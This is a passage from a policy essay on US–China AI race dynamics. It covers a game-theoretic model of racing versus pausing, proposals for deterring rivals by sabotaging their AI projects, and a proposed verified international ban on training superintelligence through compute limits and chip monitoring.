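Amodei assumes that the United States would be foolish to stop while China continued. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, published in May 2026, examines when that is true. It models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that each choose once whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Two of its seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, but the mathematics is easy to check.

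A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, it gets $1-W$, where $W$ is the size of the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get $-C$. A state that pauses and still wins is certain to stay in control, while a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control. In symbols, a state's expected payoff is

$$P[s-(1-s)C] + (1-P)[r(1-W)-(1-r)C],$$

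where $P$ is its chance of winning, $s$ is its own safety level and $r$ is its rival's. Both levels are 1 for a pause and 0.85 for a race.

Racing also improves a state's chance of winning. The size of the improvement depends on $\sigma$, which measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by about 4.5. If the two states started with equal chances, its chance rises from 50% to 82%.

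Suppose the rivals are equal and the winner takes everything, so $W = 1$ and a safe loss is worth 0. The table gives one state's payoffs for two values of $C$.

| | $C=1$, rival pauses | $C=1$, rival races | $C=5$, rival pauses | $C=5$, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 | −0.43 |
| **Race** | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.08 | −0.33 |

When $C = 1$, a catastrophe is as far below losing as winning is above it. Each state then does best by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and get 0.28 each, although they would have got 0.50 each if both had paused. The paper calls this world *Preemption*.

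When $C = 5$, the best reply to a pause is to pause, but the best reply to a race is still to race. Mutual racing and mutual pausing are both stable, so a state does better by pausing only if it is confident enough that its rival will pause too. The paper calls this world *Trust*. The state must think the chance of its rival pausing is at least 20% at $C = 5$, compared with about 79% at $C = 2$.

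For equal rivals, the world of Trust runs from about $C = 1.6$ to about $C = 8.9$. Above that, each state would pause regardless of what the other did, which the paper calls *Safe Harmony*.

The fourth world, *Subversion*, requires one state to be ahead. Suppose the frontrunner has a 90% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and $C = 2$. Each cell gives the frontrunner's payoff first.

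| | Laggard pauses | Laggard races |
|---|---|---|
| **Frontrunner pauses** | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.57, 0.18 |
| **Frontrunner races** | 0.54, −0.27 | 0.47, −0.22 |

The frontrunner does better by pausing, whether or not the laggard races, because it will probably win anyway and racing mostly adds danger. The laggard does better by racing, because otherwise it has little chance of winning. So the frontrunner pauses alone, and its chance of winning falls from 90% to 67%. The chance of catastrophe is about 5%, compared with 15% if both had raced.

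A smaller prize makes pausing more attractive. If $W$ is 0.7 instead of 1, equal rivals enter the world of Trust at about $C = 0.8$ and Safe Harmony at about $C = 5.9$. More uncertainty about the technology makes pausing even more attractive, because racing then improves a state's chances less. With $\sigma = 0.2$ and $W = 1$, the two thresholds are about 0.8 and 2.2.

These results depend on what leaders believe about the risk. If they thought racing carried a 1.5% risk instead of 15%, but improved their chances of winning by the same amount, then for any $C$ below about 25 they would race against an equal rival that paused. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, and cites polls, researchers' statements, and the safety institutes that several governments created in 2023 and 2024. But most of that evidence is about researchers and the public,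 and Trump's remarks in Shenzhen suggest that he remains more worried about regulation.

A "pause" in the model is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a moratorium, because either state can still win after pausing, but without the risk. If a pause stopped everyone from building superintelligence, its value would depend on how content each state was with the present balance of power. The model also omits elections, other countries and the difficulty of checking what a rival is doing. Still, it shows that self-interested states do not always have to race, which counts against the stronger forms of the racing claim.

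### Whether one side should win

Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules that govern it. It thinks democracies are well ahead in computing power, partly because of export controls. Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company before a US Senate committee, said that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them was the most significant factor in China's progress that others could control. Bessent likewise says the best defence against dangerous Chinese models is for American laboratories to lead.

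The four-worlds model gives this view some support. A frontrunner with a 90% chance of winning would pause even against a racing rival once $C$ passed about 1, whereas one of two equal rivals would do so only above 8.9. A secure lead could therefore make the frontrunner more cautious, but it also makes the laggard less willing to pause. Two equal rivals will each match the other's pause from about $C = 1.6$, but a laggard that far behind will do so only from about 3.7. Between those two values, both states might pause if they were equal, but with a lead that large the laggard certainly races.

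The model also takes the United States' lead as given, but the country would have to gain or keep that lead by moving fast, and then be willing to give some of it up. American companies would find that hard if they were also competing with one another.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. It is unclear how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, engineers and alliances also matter. If AI did become powerful enough to make those advantages irrelevant, Bauschard sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

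*Against racing to AGI* also doubts that the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman go further in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that a race is self-defeating because it maximises the risks of great-power war and of losing control, and that states that understand this should prefer mutual restraint. Their argument is strongest if superintelligence would be decisive, because a rival would then have a strong reason to attack before it was finished. People who expect AI to bring only a moderate advantage have less reason to fear such an attack or to hurry.

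Export controls may lose their effect over time. Asia Times reports a Chinese consensus that more restrictions will push the country's companies towards self-sufficiency. Bessent says China has ordered few of the H200 chips it is still allowed to buy under licence because it is building its own industry, which he thinks is probably many years behind. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the controls partly to the belief that whoever first builds something like artificial general intelligence wins, and argues against assuming that only one side can win.

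### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States obtained an overwhelming advantage. China might attack the American AI project before it succeeded, and the United States might do the same to a Chinese one. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a policy on this possibility in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

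Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang use the term *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy, for a position they think the leading powers are already in. They argue that a state has a reason to stop a rival that is about to build superintelligence, because the rival may dominate the world if it keeps control of the system, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't. Since each side can sabotage the other, neither should expect to win by rushing ahead.

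The threatened state could begin with spying and then use hidden cyberattacks to spoil the training of a model. If those failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. To make the arrangement more stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, build large data centres away from cities and allow some inspection.

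This policy does not require either state to trust the other or sign an agreement, and a credible threat might never have to be carried out. If the policy worked, it would also protect other countries that cannot stop a superpower's AI project themselves.

The main criticism is that sabotage could start the war it is supposed to prevent. Suppose there is a chance $q$ that a rival's project will end in disaster, a chance $f$ that sabotage would prevent this, and a chance $w$ that sabotage would lead to a war just as bad. Roughly, an attack lowers the total risk only if

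$$fq > w.$$

With $q = 15\%$ and $f = 60\%$, the chance of war would have to be below 9%. Spoiling a training run might meet that condition, but bombing a data centre on the territory of a nuclear power might not. Sabotage only delays a project. If a state had to repeat the attack every year, and each attack had a 2% chance of starting a war, the chance of war over ten years would be about 18%.

Leaders would also have to estimate $q$ during a crisis. A missile launch is visible, but a data centre running a chatbot for millions of customers may look much like one training a dangerous model. A government might react too early and attack a harmless project, or react too late and lose its protection. Training runs also often fail because of ordinary faults, and a government might blame a rival. Companies would have good reason to spread their computing over more sites and defend it better, which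 would lower $f$. Their rivals would then have a reason to attack before that work was complete.

Despite these difficulties, the threat of sabotage could make a government more open about its projects or more willing to accept limits on them. But it leaves the most dangerous judgement to a few frightened people on each side, who would have less evidence than Kennedy had in 1962.

### A verified ban on superintelligence

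*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China inspect each other instead. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it in November 2025. They think nobody knows how to make a superintelligence safe, and want to postpone building one until someone does, possibly for decades.

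Scher and colleagues propose an agreement in which the United States and China would lead a coalition and form an executive council to govern it. Other powerful states could join the council later. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join the coalition once the two superpowers have agreed. They think a ban that covered only those two would last until the next developer caught up, probably in a couple of years.

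The limits apply to the number of calculations used to train a model, because training an advanced one takes an enormous amount of computing:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than $10^{22}$ | No approval or monitoring |
| $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| More than $10^{24}$ | Forbidden |

Under the limits, nobody could legally train another model like China's DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ calculations to train. People could still use existing models.

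Enforcement would rely mostly on controlling chips, which are expensive and come from a few factories. The coalition would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and informants, and track new ones from the factory. Anyone who owned more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common AI chip, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about \$500,000 in 2025 and would need roughly two to four years of continuous work to reach the limit of $10^{24}$ calculations, so a single small group could not do much in secret. A government that hid a hundred such clusters and managed to train one model across all of them could reach the limit in a week or two.

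At first, inspectors would work inside the monitored facilities. Later, tamper-resistant devices in the chips might show whether someone was training a new model or running an old one, so fewer visits would be needed. The United States and China could each verify compliance without having to rely on an international body. The coalition could punish violators with sanctions and, as a last resort, disrupt their projects. This plan therefore also includes the threat of sabotage, but states would agree beforehand on what justified it.

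Controlling research is harder. As algorithms improve, developers need fewer calculations to reach a given level of ability. If the number fell by two thirds each year, a model trained with $10^{24}$ calculations three years from now would be about as capable as one trained with 27 times as many today. The coalition would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence, and look for violations by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. But a few people can develop an algorithm on ordinary computers, which satellites can't detect. The difficulty of controlling research is the plan's main technical weakness, and Scher and colleagues accept that further advances in AI could make the plan less effective.

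As with atomic inspections in 1946, inspectors under the plan would have to see enough to be convinced without learning too many secrets. Chips make this easier because they are easier to count than ideas, but armies now use the same kinds of chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that secrets could leak, that the plan would give up the American lead and some of AI's benefits, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

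In the four-worlds model's example with $C = 5$, inspections need only convince each state that there is a 20% chance the other has really paused. If leaders put $C$ at 1, even perfect inspections would not help without penalties that changed the payoffs, because each state would prefer to race against a rival it knew had paused.

### The danger of joint control

If the United States and China ran the world's advanced AI together, they would create the same danger as a world government, because no other country would be strong enough to oppose them. The danger depends on what they control jointly. Scher and colleagues mention proposals for a single global project that would develop AI so that countries did not have to race. If it succeeded, whoever directed it could have obedient AI far more capable than anyone else's, and that exclusive access would make a coup easier. A ban is less dangerous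 because it leaves nobody with a superintelligence. It would still create an organisation that knew where nearly all advanced chips were, questioned researchers and could disrupt projects in other countries. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan creates "some pathways for authoritarian risk", though they think the present course carries more of that risk.

Other countries might also see the ban as a way for the two superpowers to preserve their position. According to Asia Times, China had AI partnerships with 28 countries by July 2026, and some of those countries may hope for more from AI than a monitored share of existing models. The Toda Peace Institute proposes that a body with broader legitimacy have the power to restrict dangerous systems, and that the countries most exposed to biological and cyber attacks help set the standards.

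Independent verification offers some protection. Under the plan by Scher and colleagues, American and Chinese inspectors would look for each other's violations, and each government would gain by exposing the other. The two countries would remain rivals with separate armies, and a secret project in either would have to deceive the other's intelligence service. This protection would fail if both governments wanted to break the rules together, or if a small group took control of one government and secured the other's silence.

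If changing the rules required every member's consent, a larger council would make such collusion harder, but each extra member could also block a necessary change, such as tighter limits on training as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues prefer to require only a few governments' approval for changes so that the coalition can respond quickly.
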